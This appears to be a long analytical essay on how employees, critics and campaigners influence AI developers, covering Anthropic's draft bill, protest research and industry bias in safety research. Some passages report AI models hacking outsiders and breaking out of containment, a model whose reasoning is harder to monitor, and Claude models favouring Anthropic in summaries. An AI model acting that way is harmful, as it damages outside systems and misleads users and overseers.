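Before these events, Soares and Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued online about whether researchers should say publicly that they would like everyone, including their own employer, to stop. Soares thought even 12 respected people in one company could change what their colleagues, and eventually their leaders, felt able to say. Nanda thought public statements cause problems with the press and might lead senior managers to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. He preferred to write a strong internal memo and persuade particular decision-makers. He also doubted that more than 50 of the companies' thousands of employees would make such a statement.

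The July letter shows that a milder request can attract wide support, but it does not prove Soares wrong about the number, because it asked for a slowdown and he wanted people to ask for a stop. Wang signed the letter and lost her job within three months, but nobody has produced evidence that the two are connected or reported that a company dismissed anyone for signing. Employees seem fairly safe when they express opinions about the industry as a whole. They run a much greater risk when they discuss their employer's unreleased models with outsiders, even as part of their job. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few cases at two companies, and outsiders would not hear about quieter penalties such as a missed promotion.

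Balesni's case is the best test of Nanda's advice because he did much of what Nanda recommends, circulating a proposal internally and taking it to people with power. OpenAI's research leaders now say they agree that keeping models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. He may be partly responsible for that, but the company has not announced that it will avoid the designs he opposed. Working through internal channels did not protect his job, though he may have lost it because of his contact with Greenblatt.

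Quiet persuasion may succeed more often than this suggests, because outsiders seldom learn why a company dropped a bad idea. But an employee who stays silent inside the company as well as in public has no influence to preserve. One former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind, who used to agree with Nanda, recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly that persisted even when he barely cared about keeping his job. He came to think that quietly seeking influence achieves little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo against speaking honestly.

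He suggested choosing actions for which dismissal would be plainly unjust, so that even punishment would help the cause. The dispute at OpenAI shows how hard that is, because a company can cite a confidential breach and leave the public unable to judge whether the dismissal was fair. Employees who want to dissent and stay should therefore get written permission before talking to outsiders, and use approved channels.

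## Influence from outside: criticism, campaigns and protest

Journalists, campaigners and independent researchers don't work for AI developers, so developers can't fire them for criticism. However, they know less about a developer than its employees do, and can still face repercussions for speaking out. Advocates disagree about whether developers receive too little criticism or too much of the wrong kind.

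### Two views of criticism

Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, has called criticism of AI developers an under-incentivised public good, meaning one that benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. When someone finds a serious gap in a company's safety plan, legislators and the public benefit, but the critic alone risks the company's displeasure. Many people in AI safety hope to work for a developer, and Wasil thinks they are right to expect that a reputation for criticism would prevent this. The companies and one large funder with similar views also controlled much of the field's money. Groups that openly criticised the companies came to be seen as unserious or untrustworthy. Wasil accepted that some doubts about these groups were genuine but thought people had amplified them.

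A researcher who ran a website scoring companies' safety practices partly disagreed. Senior people in the field had responded very warmly to the site, and the researcher preferred to call such work evaluation rather than criticism, because criticism is useful only if it is accurate. Wasil replied that a detailed scorecard threatens a company much less than an attack on its whole strategy.

Critics may also face legal demands. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. In *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Landymore reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog called The Midas Project, says OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to. OpenAI suspected its critics of taking Musk's money. Johnston says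 his group never had, and that insurance brokers refused to insure it after the news coverage. A company in a lawsuit can reasonably ask whether its opponent is funding a campaign against it. But it doesn't need a list of former employees to find out, and demanding one gives former employees a reason not to talk to other watchdogs.

Andrew Critch (2023), by contrast, argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* that people were attacking OpenAI so much because it had released products and published its views, which gave anyone something to object to. He called this "shooting the messenger" and thought it was teaching present and future companies to be less forthright. Critch had himself signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, wanted the American government to stop Microsoft from training large models, and put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%.

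He also blamed rude safety advocates for a decline in the quality of comments about AI risk by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. This explanation is hard to test, since LeCun might have kept disagreeing with polite critics too.

One reader replied that OpenAI had chosen Microsoft as a partner, so it was odd to condemn one and be lenient with the other. Another didn't think OpenAI deserved credit for letting the public see its models, because almost any company with an impressive product would sell it. This reader thought the effect of OpenAI's early releases depended on what drives AI progress. If the main constraint is the price of computing power, the releases showed people what was coming without making it arrive sooner. If the main constraint is new ideas, OpenAI had brought advanced AI closer, by a rough guess of three to seven years, and was being thanked for warning people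 about a danger it had increased. The reader leaned towards the second view.

Wasil's and Critch's arguments are compatible, because a chatbot that anyone can use may draw many complaints while careful studies of a company's safety policy are rare. Someone who accepts both arguments would write more of these studies, including some of companies that publish little.

### When a company will admit a fault

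A simple calculation makes Critch's argument more precise. Let D be the penalty a company pays for disclosing a fault, C the penalty it pays if outsiders find out that it hid the fault, and p the chance that they do. A company that cares only about penalties will disclose the fault if

D < p × C.

If the penalty for being caught hiding a fault (C) is 10 and the chance of being caught (p) is 20%, a developer that hides the fault faces an average penalty of 2. Disclosure is the better choice only if its penalty is below 2. If critics respond to an honest report with a penalty of 3, they make concealment the better choice, even though being caught would be more than three times as bad.

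Critics can lower the penalty for disclosure, but some faults deserve severe criticism. If disclosing a fault brings a penalty of 5 and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty for being caught hiding it must exceed 25 to make disclosure the better choice. Raising the chance of discovery is usually better. At 60%, a penalty of 10 for hiding the fault is enough. Whistleblower protection, evaluators with good access and investigative reporting all raise that chance without requiring critics to be lenient.

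Critch's worry therefore justifies noticeably milder criticism when a company reports its own fault, but not silence. Critics should say why they are being milder, and should be mildest about faults that outsiders would probably never have found. A developer deserves little credit for admitting an attack on another company, which is hard to hide because the victim may notice. It deserves much more for reporting that a model misbehaved during training, where only its own staff could see.

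The formula leaves out the benefits that disclosure can bring. Releasing a chatbot earns money, so criticism was unlikely to make OpenAI hide its products, and Critch's argument is weak in this case. It is stronger for incident reports and worrying test results, which earn nothing. Even in those cases, critics control only part of the penalty, because a company must also consider lawsuits, investors and regulators.

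Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI developers discourage current employees from discussing existential risk in public, mostly through cultural pressure, and that staff sometimes lack permission to do so, especially at Anthropic. Critch's theory would predict this, but ordinary corporate caution would also explain it.

### Anthropic's draft law

In October 2026 critics had to decide how to treat a developer that had proposed regulation of its own industry, but in private. Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic was quietly showing members of Congress a draft federal law on frontier AI. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* in The Straits Times.

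Anthropic's draft bill would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and submit to regular outside evaluation. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Most of the criticism was about four other provisions. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on 18 October in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

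| Subject | What the draft said | Critics' objection | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court in Washington that catastrophic harm is imminent | The government would rarely manage this in time | Courts should apply a meaningful standard, but the power must be usable; discussion continues |
| Size of the harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Too high | The figures come from Californian law, and it is probably time to reconsider them |
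| State laws | Federal rules replace state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | This would remove stronger protections | It will rewrite this part and make the states' remaining role clearer |
| Evaluators | They register with the government, and developers may pay them | Without licensing, developers can choose the most lenient | It will propose requirements and is studying ways to prevent this |

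Wiblin thought the first provision mattered most. The department would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work, the judge would not have to defer to its opinion, and an order would expire after 45 days unless the department proved its case again. He wasn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as an imminent risk under the draft's wording. He found this strange coming from a company whose chief executive puts the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

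The draft also listed the power to halt a dangerous model among the powers that states would lose. Wiblin noticed that, through a drafting gap, the text did not connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, so states would have kept the power under the text as written. He still thought the clause showed what Anthropic intended. This mattered in practice because eight states were already suing OpenAI and asking for a ban on further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards.

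Anthropic had reason to fear a government that could easily switch off its models. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Wiblin accepted that officials might use a broad power to extract political concessions while ignoring real dangers. But he pointed out that Anthropic could have left the power with states such as California, or let state attorneys general apply to the same federal court. Either change would have addressed the fear of one hostile administration while keeping a way to stop a reckless company. This is the best argument against the draft because it holds even if Anthropic's main worry is justified.

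Other criticisms were weaker. The harm threshold was not unusual. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) shows that a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives had used the same figures in June to define catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz complained that an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would not trigger anything under such figures. He is right that it could not by itself have justified blocking a model, but Cimino said the draft separately required developers to report when a model breaks out of containment and gets into outside systems, which appears to cover that attack.

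The same two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would license evaluators and let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). Anthropic's draft was weaker on both points. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the draft for letting developers write and relax their own safety standards, but praised the access it gave to evaluators.

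Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's leaked draft bill "pretty reasonable" and credited the company with offering more than other frontier developers had. He also wanted new bills to go further than the FRONTIER Act, because politics had moved towards safety since July. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* also quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who agreed with Bullock's analysis but was "viscerally angry" and thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures the company was proposing. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, judged the draft weaker than that.

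The Russian technology site iXBT reported that David Sacks, who once oversaw AI policy at the White House, criticised the draft from the other side, saying it could apply to much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. Criticism from both sides is little evidence that Anthropic was right, since a badly designed proposal can also displease both.

Amodei wrote a public reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei said that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size were not "harshly criticized basically every day". He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but argued that its sacrifices for safety far outweighed Calvin's examples. For example, he said, it had held back a class of models called Mythos from general release between February and June, and had kept its filters against biological weapons so strict that competitors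 used them as a selling point against it.

Critics therefore won promises of changes from Anthropic within two days of the leak, though mostly on points the company could easily concede. When Wiblin wrote in early November, Anthropic had not offered to let states halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 5 November, still describes the text as an early, private draft, and no legislator had introduced it by then.

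Because criticism affects what developers choose to disclose, Anthropic's secrecy probably deserved harsher criticism than its decision to make a proposal. Anthropic published its framework in June but privately circulated the legal text, which contained the troubling clauses. Penalising that secrecy discourages it. Attacking Anthropic merely for having a proposal would encourage other developers to lobby by telephone, which leaves no draft to leak. Bullock avoided this danger by comparing the text with a rival bill and giving Anthropic credit where its text was better. The comparison also gave Anthropic specific faults to fix.

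### What criticism has changed

Wiblin used the draft as one of three examples in an argument for holding AI companies to account. The others were OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and new contract clauses at Google that 80,000 Hours describes as "gagging staff". He thinks AI is moving too fast for anyone to rely on legislation alone, so journalists and well-informed critics must be able to respond to misconduct immediately. He calls the record of such work "pretty remarkable" given how little effort has gone into it.

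Several cases support him. After the press revealed in 2024 that OpenAI had agreements barring former employees from criticising it, the company released them from those agreements. In 2026 it backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. Bullock called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. The following month, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the shield, and it endorsed a much stronger bill requiring outside audits. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that OpenAI said people had mistaken its silence about the shield for approval, though the first bill's sponsor had called that bill an OpenAI initiative. Anthropic told Congress that misconfiguration best explained incidents in which its models hacked outsiders, but later retreated from that statement.

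It is less clear how much of this the critics caused. Transformer left open whether OpenAI had come to appreciate the danger or had only noticed that politics was changing. The cases are also limited as evidence, because each company gave up only a contract term, a position on a bill or a form of words, and none had to slow its research or lose much revenue. Critics have achieved less where a change would have demanded more of the company. OpenAI never gave its superalignment team the promised computing power, despite the embarrassment, and Anthropic did not restore its pledge to pause after critics objected to its removal.

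Wiblin's claim is therefore fair for modest changes. Criticism seems to work best when it targets a specific act that the company's own staff find hard to defend and that the company can easily reverse. A list of known successes probably exaggerates the success rate, because people remember reversals better than the many complaints that companies ignored. But some criticism may succeed invisibly, when a company drops a plan because it expects an outcry.

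### Protest and campaigns

Other advocates try to change what the public and legislators demand. PauseAI organises demonstrations and lobbies for an international treaty that would halt frontier AI development until it is safe to continue. ControlAI, a London nonprofit, focuses on legislators, briefing them in person and asking them to back a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had agreed. This shows that direct requests can reach politicians who had never worked on AI, although backing a statement commits them to much less than a vote does.

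A few protesters went further and held hunger strikes. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco that lasted about a month. Michaël Trazzi held a shorter one outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if other companies did the same. Neither company met the strikers' demands. A year later Hassabis welcomed the direction of Amodei's proposal for a slower pace, but the attack on Hugging Face is a far better explanation for that than the hunger strike.

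In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat. The company and the authorities attributed the threat to an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes building superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. The incident gave companies a reason to treat protesters as a security problem, although one person's alleged threat is not evidence of what thousands of other campaigners intend.

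Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* used the incident to ask whether the field should seek broad public support. Advocates who worked through governments and companies had some successes, including safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump cancelled the order and the EU planned to weaken and delay its law. Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest, concluded in a 2025 report that most AI safety advocacy depended too much on experts and was "disconnected from broader public energy". It thought social movements could be critical in making companies and governments proceed as cautiously as the public wants.

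The researcher Anton Leicht disagrees. He expects a mass movement to adopt crude slogans and bad proposals, and to put reasonable organisations at risk of being associated with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that people who poorly understand the problem would overwhelm the movement, and mentions the dispute over how much water data centres use. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, thinks that technical and policy people underestimate the public. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US wants support from both American parties because he saw climate change become a partisan issue.

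Public opinion moved in the autumn of 2026. In polling that Mowshowitz cites, nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, and 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. Nate Soares, who once struggled to get legislators' attention, said that at least six members of Congress came to a meeting he had arranged with just one.

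Jacob Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face probably did more to cause this than any demonstration. But campaigners had prepared some legislators for it. Representative Greg Casar, for instance, had become worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. An outside campaign may achieve little for years and still determine what politicians ask for once an incident frightens them.

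### What studies of radical protest found

Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical flank helps or harms moderates in two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, described identically to everyone, and a second group whose tactics or aims varied. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims alone did not increase support for the moderate group.

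Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden (2024) found a similar result when they studied a real protest. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in a week-long campaign. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after it. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to about 53%. The campaign was national news, so the researchers had no comparable group that had not been exposed to it, and something else may have caused part of the change.

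These findings provide little evidence about how much radical tactics harm a movement as a whole, because a moderate organisation can gain supporters while its cause loses them. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests made people less supportive of the movements behind them.

The results apply only partly to AI safety. The contrast between radicals and moderates should work for any subject, and people who have just heard about a hunger strike may find a request for independent audits modest. But this requires the public to know that both groups exist. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades, whereas few people could name an AI safety organisation, so the public may associate a protester's behaviour with everyone who worries about AI. The AI protests of 2025 were also far smaller than the campaign that blocked one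 of Europe's busiest motorways.

Much AI safety work depends on a few executives, officials and engineers whose opinions these surveys did not measure. Some of these people know the moderates personally and don't need a contrast with radicals to find them reasonable. After a threat, others might become more cautious about letting any outsider into the building. The experiments do not justify violence. They measured what people said about groups in a questionnaire, and left out injuries, prosecutions and new restrictions on peaceful protest.

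### Whether moderates and radicals help each other

The dispute over Anthropic's draft shows how measured and angry criticism can reinforce each other without coordination. Bullock calmly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, while Calvin attacked it angrily. Bullock then wrote that Calvin's "righteous anger" had inspired him to add another objection, the lack of licensing for evaluators. Two days after the leak, Cimino said Anthropic was working on requirements for evaluators. Nobody can say which critic moved the company, but Calvin's anger made the issue harder to ignore, and Anthropic could see from Bullock's comparison what to change. Both men also accepted the same facts, so Anthropic could not rebut either of them by quoting the other.

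Relations are much worse when radicals make moderates their target. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira interviewed Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US. She called Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic, described Mowshowitz's work as "the definition of regulatory capture", and criticised Yudkowsky and Shapira himself, who is a member of her organisation. Her view follows from her belief that nobody who works at Anthropic can be serious about safety. If she is right that respected employees make the race look acceptable, shaming them might discourage others from joining.

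Her approach could still alienate useful allies such as Mowshowitz, who was among the harshest critics of Anthropic's draft. Campaigners need people who can read a bill closely and have an audience inside the companies. Her approach could also cancel the benefit that moderates gained in the radical flank experiments, since someone who hears a campaigner call the moderates corrupt may decide to trust neither group. Critics also lose a source of information if worried employees don't talk to them because they expect contempt.

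Moderates can cause the split as well. If they treat every demonstrator as a danger to their reputation, they lose the pressure that makes their own proposals look like a compromise, and they confirm the suspicion that they care most about keeping their access. Rogers thinks the climate movement survived sharp disagreements over tactics because its members shared the aim of limiting warming. AI safety advocates do not yet have such a shared aim, since some want development to stop and others want it to continue with better precautions. They do agree on some narrower demands, such as honest incident reports and a government able to halt a dangerous model, and that was enough agreement for Bullock and Calvin to press Anthropic over its draft.

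## How closeness to developers affects the credibility of safety research

When a developer employs a researcher, funds a study or supplies the model, the tie may bias the findings or lead outsiders to reject sound ones. A team at Google DeepMind could run an unbiased experiment and still fail to persuade a legislator who notices only the company's name. Readers could also accept a biased result because the evaluator who published it has a reputation for independence.

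No published study seems to have measured whether ties to developers bias the findings of AI safety research. The closest evidence concerns AI research in general, research on other industries, and what researchers think of one another.

### How bias could enter

Ties to a company can bias research even when nobody falsifies a result. Lisa Bero of the University of Sydney and her colleagues, who reviewed studies of drug trials, listed ways a sponsor can influence a trial, including the framing of the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions (Medical Xpress, *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*, 2017).

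In AI safety, the choice of research question may matter most. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) mentions OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants among the programmes that mainly funded technical work on alignment. Even if every study funded this way were sound, the field would learn more about how to align a model than about how the model affects its users. Outside researchers also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which further narrows the questions they can study.

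A company that runs ten safety tests and publishes only the eight with reassuring results can mislead readers even if every number it reports is accurate. Wording can also mislead, since "obeyed in 97% of tests" and "disobeyed in 3% of tests" describe the same result. An academic who hopes to work for the company has a reason to choose the milder wording, even if the company has never contacted them.

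Researchers now also use developers' models to search and summarise evidence. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some companies' models play down controversies about their maker, in ways that only large statistical tests detect. Claude models were often partial to Anthropic, though they disclosed the conflict of interest in a small fraction of samples. Someone who uses Claude to summarise evidence about Anthropic could therefore pick up a bias without any tie to the company. Using models from several companies, as the paper recommends, would help.

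*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares big technology companies with the tobacco industry. It argues that they fund academia to look socially responsible, to influence university events and decisions and the questions scientists pursue, and to find receptive academics. Finding receptive academics requires no corruption. If a company funds only people who already agree with it, nobody changes their mind, but those people publish more and train more students.

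The comparison with tobacco companies explains how companies could influence research, but it doesn't show whether or how much they changed any finding. It is also imperfect for AI safety, because tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of several AI developers say that theirs might kill everyone.

### Who pays for AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified their funders from the acknowledgements. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. Those papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers that declared no funding.

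The study's most prominent figures are less reliable. They put the share of high-impact papers at 12% for those with industry funding, 4% for those with other funding and 2% for those with none. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each, so the citation threshold differs by group. An industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while one with public or nonprofit funding needed 893. Dividing by the number of papers also favours a small group. The medians are a fairer comparison, and they still show a large gap.

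The title also claims "greater insularity" and a "larger recency bias". Industry-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than average, but papers with other funding and unfunded papers each cited their own group by an even larger margin. Industry-funded papers cited work that was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 5.03 years for unfunded papers, a difference of about three months.

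None of these figures shows whether the papers were right. Citations may be high because companies release widely used tools, such as Meta's PyTorch, or because they hire well-known people. But if industry money did bias results, the errors would spread further than other researchers' errors.

Gnewuch and Ruas also cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had an author with financial ties to a big technology company. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through past funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties went undisclosed. The ties were concentrated in a small group of scientists with long-lasting industry relationships. Undisclosed ties were also common among reviewers and editors.

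Research with industry ties also tended to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features. This is the best evidence that researchers with industry ties choose different questions, but it doesn't show that the ties cause the difference. Companies may have found it easier to work with scientists who were never interested in those features. AI safety research may be more exposed to industry influence than social media research, because studying the most advanced models from the inside requires a developer's help.

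### What researchers say about industry findings

Most of the evidence on whether outsiders disbelieve sound research is opinion. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mainly about whether the field should do more research with human participants. Industry came up in some of the interviews. A policy manager at a nonprofit said companies have business reasons to make their models look robust, and thought it "very problematic" that people defer to company scientists. Others doubted the rigour or neutrality of industry research. One academic wanted companies to behave more like academics when their research is risky.

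A student working on technical safety said that people in AI safety are probably prejudiced too, because they think much of the good research has come from outside traditional academia. The same affiliation may therefore reassure one reader and put off another. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, and Bo and colleagues didn't test whether an affiliation changed how people judged a particular finding, so they can't show how common or harmful the distrust is.

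### The comparison with drug trials

Researchers have measured how industry funding relates to findings in medicine, but not in AI safety. They typically take trials from one area and compare how often those with and without industry funding favour the treatment. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 such studies for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The studies covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

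*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reports that industry-sponsored studies were more likely than independent ones to have favourable results on whether a treatment works, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. The risk ratio for favourable conclusions was 1.34, and conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. The estimate for harms was too uncertain to show a difference either way.

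Sponsored trials did no worse on most of the usual quality checks, such as whether they followed up their patients. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that standard assessments cannot explain. If AI research is similar, a reviewer could read a developer's paper carefully, find nothing wrong and still have reason to discount it. However, part of the gap may not be due to bias, because companies may mainly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work.

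More recent trials show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's treatment, against 80% of those with mixed funding. But *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that five of 11 studies of surgical research found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* noted in 2013 that much less was known about sponsorship in basic science. A lot of AI safety research is more like basic science than like a drug trial.

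Sponsors of drug research and AI safety research differ most in what they want from it. A drug company almost always gains if its drug works. An AI developer may gain from a finding that its own model is safe, but also from a finding that AI in general, or a competitor's model, is dangerous. Readers who want to correct for bias must first work out which finding the developer would prefer.

The Cochrane exercise would be hard to repeat for AI safety because few questions in the field have attracted enough comparable studies. A researcher would need almost 200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 64% at the usual 5% significance level.

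### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting work or statements as contributions to safety in a way that improves a developer's image more than it reduces risk. The work may be honest and even useful, and the people who did it may not know how the company will use it.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that score a model's behaviour. One thought companies often publicise benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". He saw no clear consequence of a good or bad score, except that a good one lets a company say its product is okay. Interviewees in industry said their own safety evaluations used user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, rather than published benchmarks. Those methods may well be better, but a company that relies on them isn't basing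 its decisions on the published score.

One test for safetywashing is to ask what the company would have done if the research had produced a bad result. The work affects risk if a bad result would have delayed a release or led to a new safeguard, but it is mostly advertising if the company would have released the model anyway and kept the result to itself. Outsiders can rarely observe this directly, but they can check whether the company said in advance what would count as failure, and whether it has ever acted on a failure. The test is unfair to early research, which may not affect any decision for years. For such research, it is better to ask whether the company claims more for the work than the researchers do.

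OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra is a mixed case. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one internal test of computer use, 3.4% of Astra's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 18.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those numbers reflect well on OpenAI, but it also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI released Astra anyway, then shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in internal tests. Bad results therefore sometimes change what OpenAI does, which safetywashing would not require.

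### The suspicion that safety research serves incumbents

Some critics suspect that AI safety as a whole gives large companies a respectable reason to shut out competitors. The companies have an obvious commercial motive. Mozilla estimated in a September 2026 report, cited by Tom's Hardware, that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were only a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. Many of the open models are Chinese, and they cost less to run. In July OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about them, and OpenAI reportedly supports a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

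Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the calls for a slower pace "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe feared that governments would let the companies form a "safety cartel". But Loke thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial anxiety, and von Thun thinks they sincerely hold many of their views on safety.

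The timing is weak evidence, because the attack on Hugging Face that same summer would have prompted calls for caution whatever Chinese models cost. The content of a proposal is better evidence. Restrictions on chip sales to China help American developers whether or not AI is dangerous, so a developer's support for them is little evidence of concern about safety. Support for mandatory, strict outside testing is stronger evidence, because such testing burdens the developer. Von Thun prefers laws like the European Union's AI Act, which people beyond the industry's leaders helped to shape. The Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, secure them and report incidents.

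A finding that suits OpenAI can still be true. People can remove an open model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and then publish the altered version. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, doubts that this benefits security research enough to outweigh the harm. A study confirming her view would help OpenAI's lobbyists even if the researchers had never dealt with the company. The researchers could reduce suspicion that they favour OpenAI by testing closed models as rigorously and publishing both sets of results together.

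### Whether hostility makes research more believable

Researchers can escape this suspicion by attacking developers in public, and some may be tempted to, but bias can enter critics' work in the same ways. Critics have donors and followers too, and a reassuring result would embarrass someone who has predicted disaster for years. A campaign group that tests twenty models for deception and publicises only the two that deceived is reporting selectively, just as a company does when it hides its worst results. No study seems to have measured bias among critics of AI developers either.

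Hostility towards developers also changes which readers doubt the research more than it reduces doubt overall. It may win over an academic who distrusts industry but lose an engineer who thinks campaigners don't understand the technology. Readers have better reason to believe someone whose verdicts vary with the evidence. METR criticised the reasoning in one of Anthropic's risk reports and found most of the redactions in another reasonable. If METR routinely condemned or praised such reports, readers would have learned nothing about either one from its verdicts.

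### Remedies

Some remedies reduce bias, while others mainly help readers allow for it.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | Readers can allow for a conflict of interest | The bias itself |
| Independent funding | Pressure to please a sponsor | Dependence on developers for models and data |
| Registered plans | Changes to the analysis after seeing the results | A convenient choice of question |
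| Open data and code | Errors that other people can find | Evidence too dangerous or secret to publish |
| Replication | Results that only one team can produce | Questions that nobody asked |

Disclosure takes the least effort, and it can cover a great deal. The checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requires researchers to declare past and present funding, free computing power or model access, jobs, shares and relatives at companies with an interest in language models, whether or not they think these affected the work. One author declared a job at a bank, and another a public grant that had paid for about $70 of model use.

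*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a RAND paper, is unusually specific about its conflicts of interest. Its disclosure statement lists the recommendations that match services sold by the security company Irregular and those that could expand the market for Watertight AI's products. Readers therefore know which recommendations to check first, but not how much to discount them.

Public and nonprofit funders supported about half of the papers that Gnewuch and Ruas examined, so independent money is available. In AI safety, donors with no financial stake in AI developers are harder to find. Dustin Moskovitz, a major funder of the field, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Independent funders would also have to pay for expensive studies. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed could not run a $300,000 study with human participants after losing a grant, while another put the cost of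 a computational paper at under $1,000.

Published plans may do little to stop studies from favouring their sponsors. In the drug trials of 2019 to 2022, 90% of those with a full protocol available favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be chance. A plan does at least let readers see where a study departed from it.

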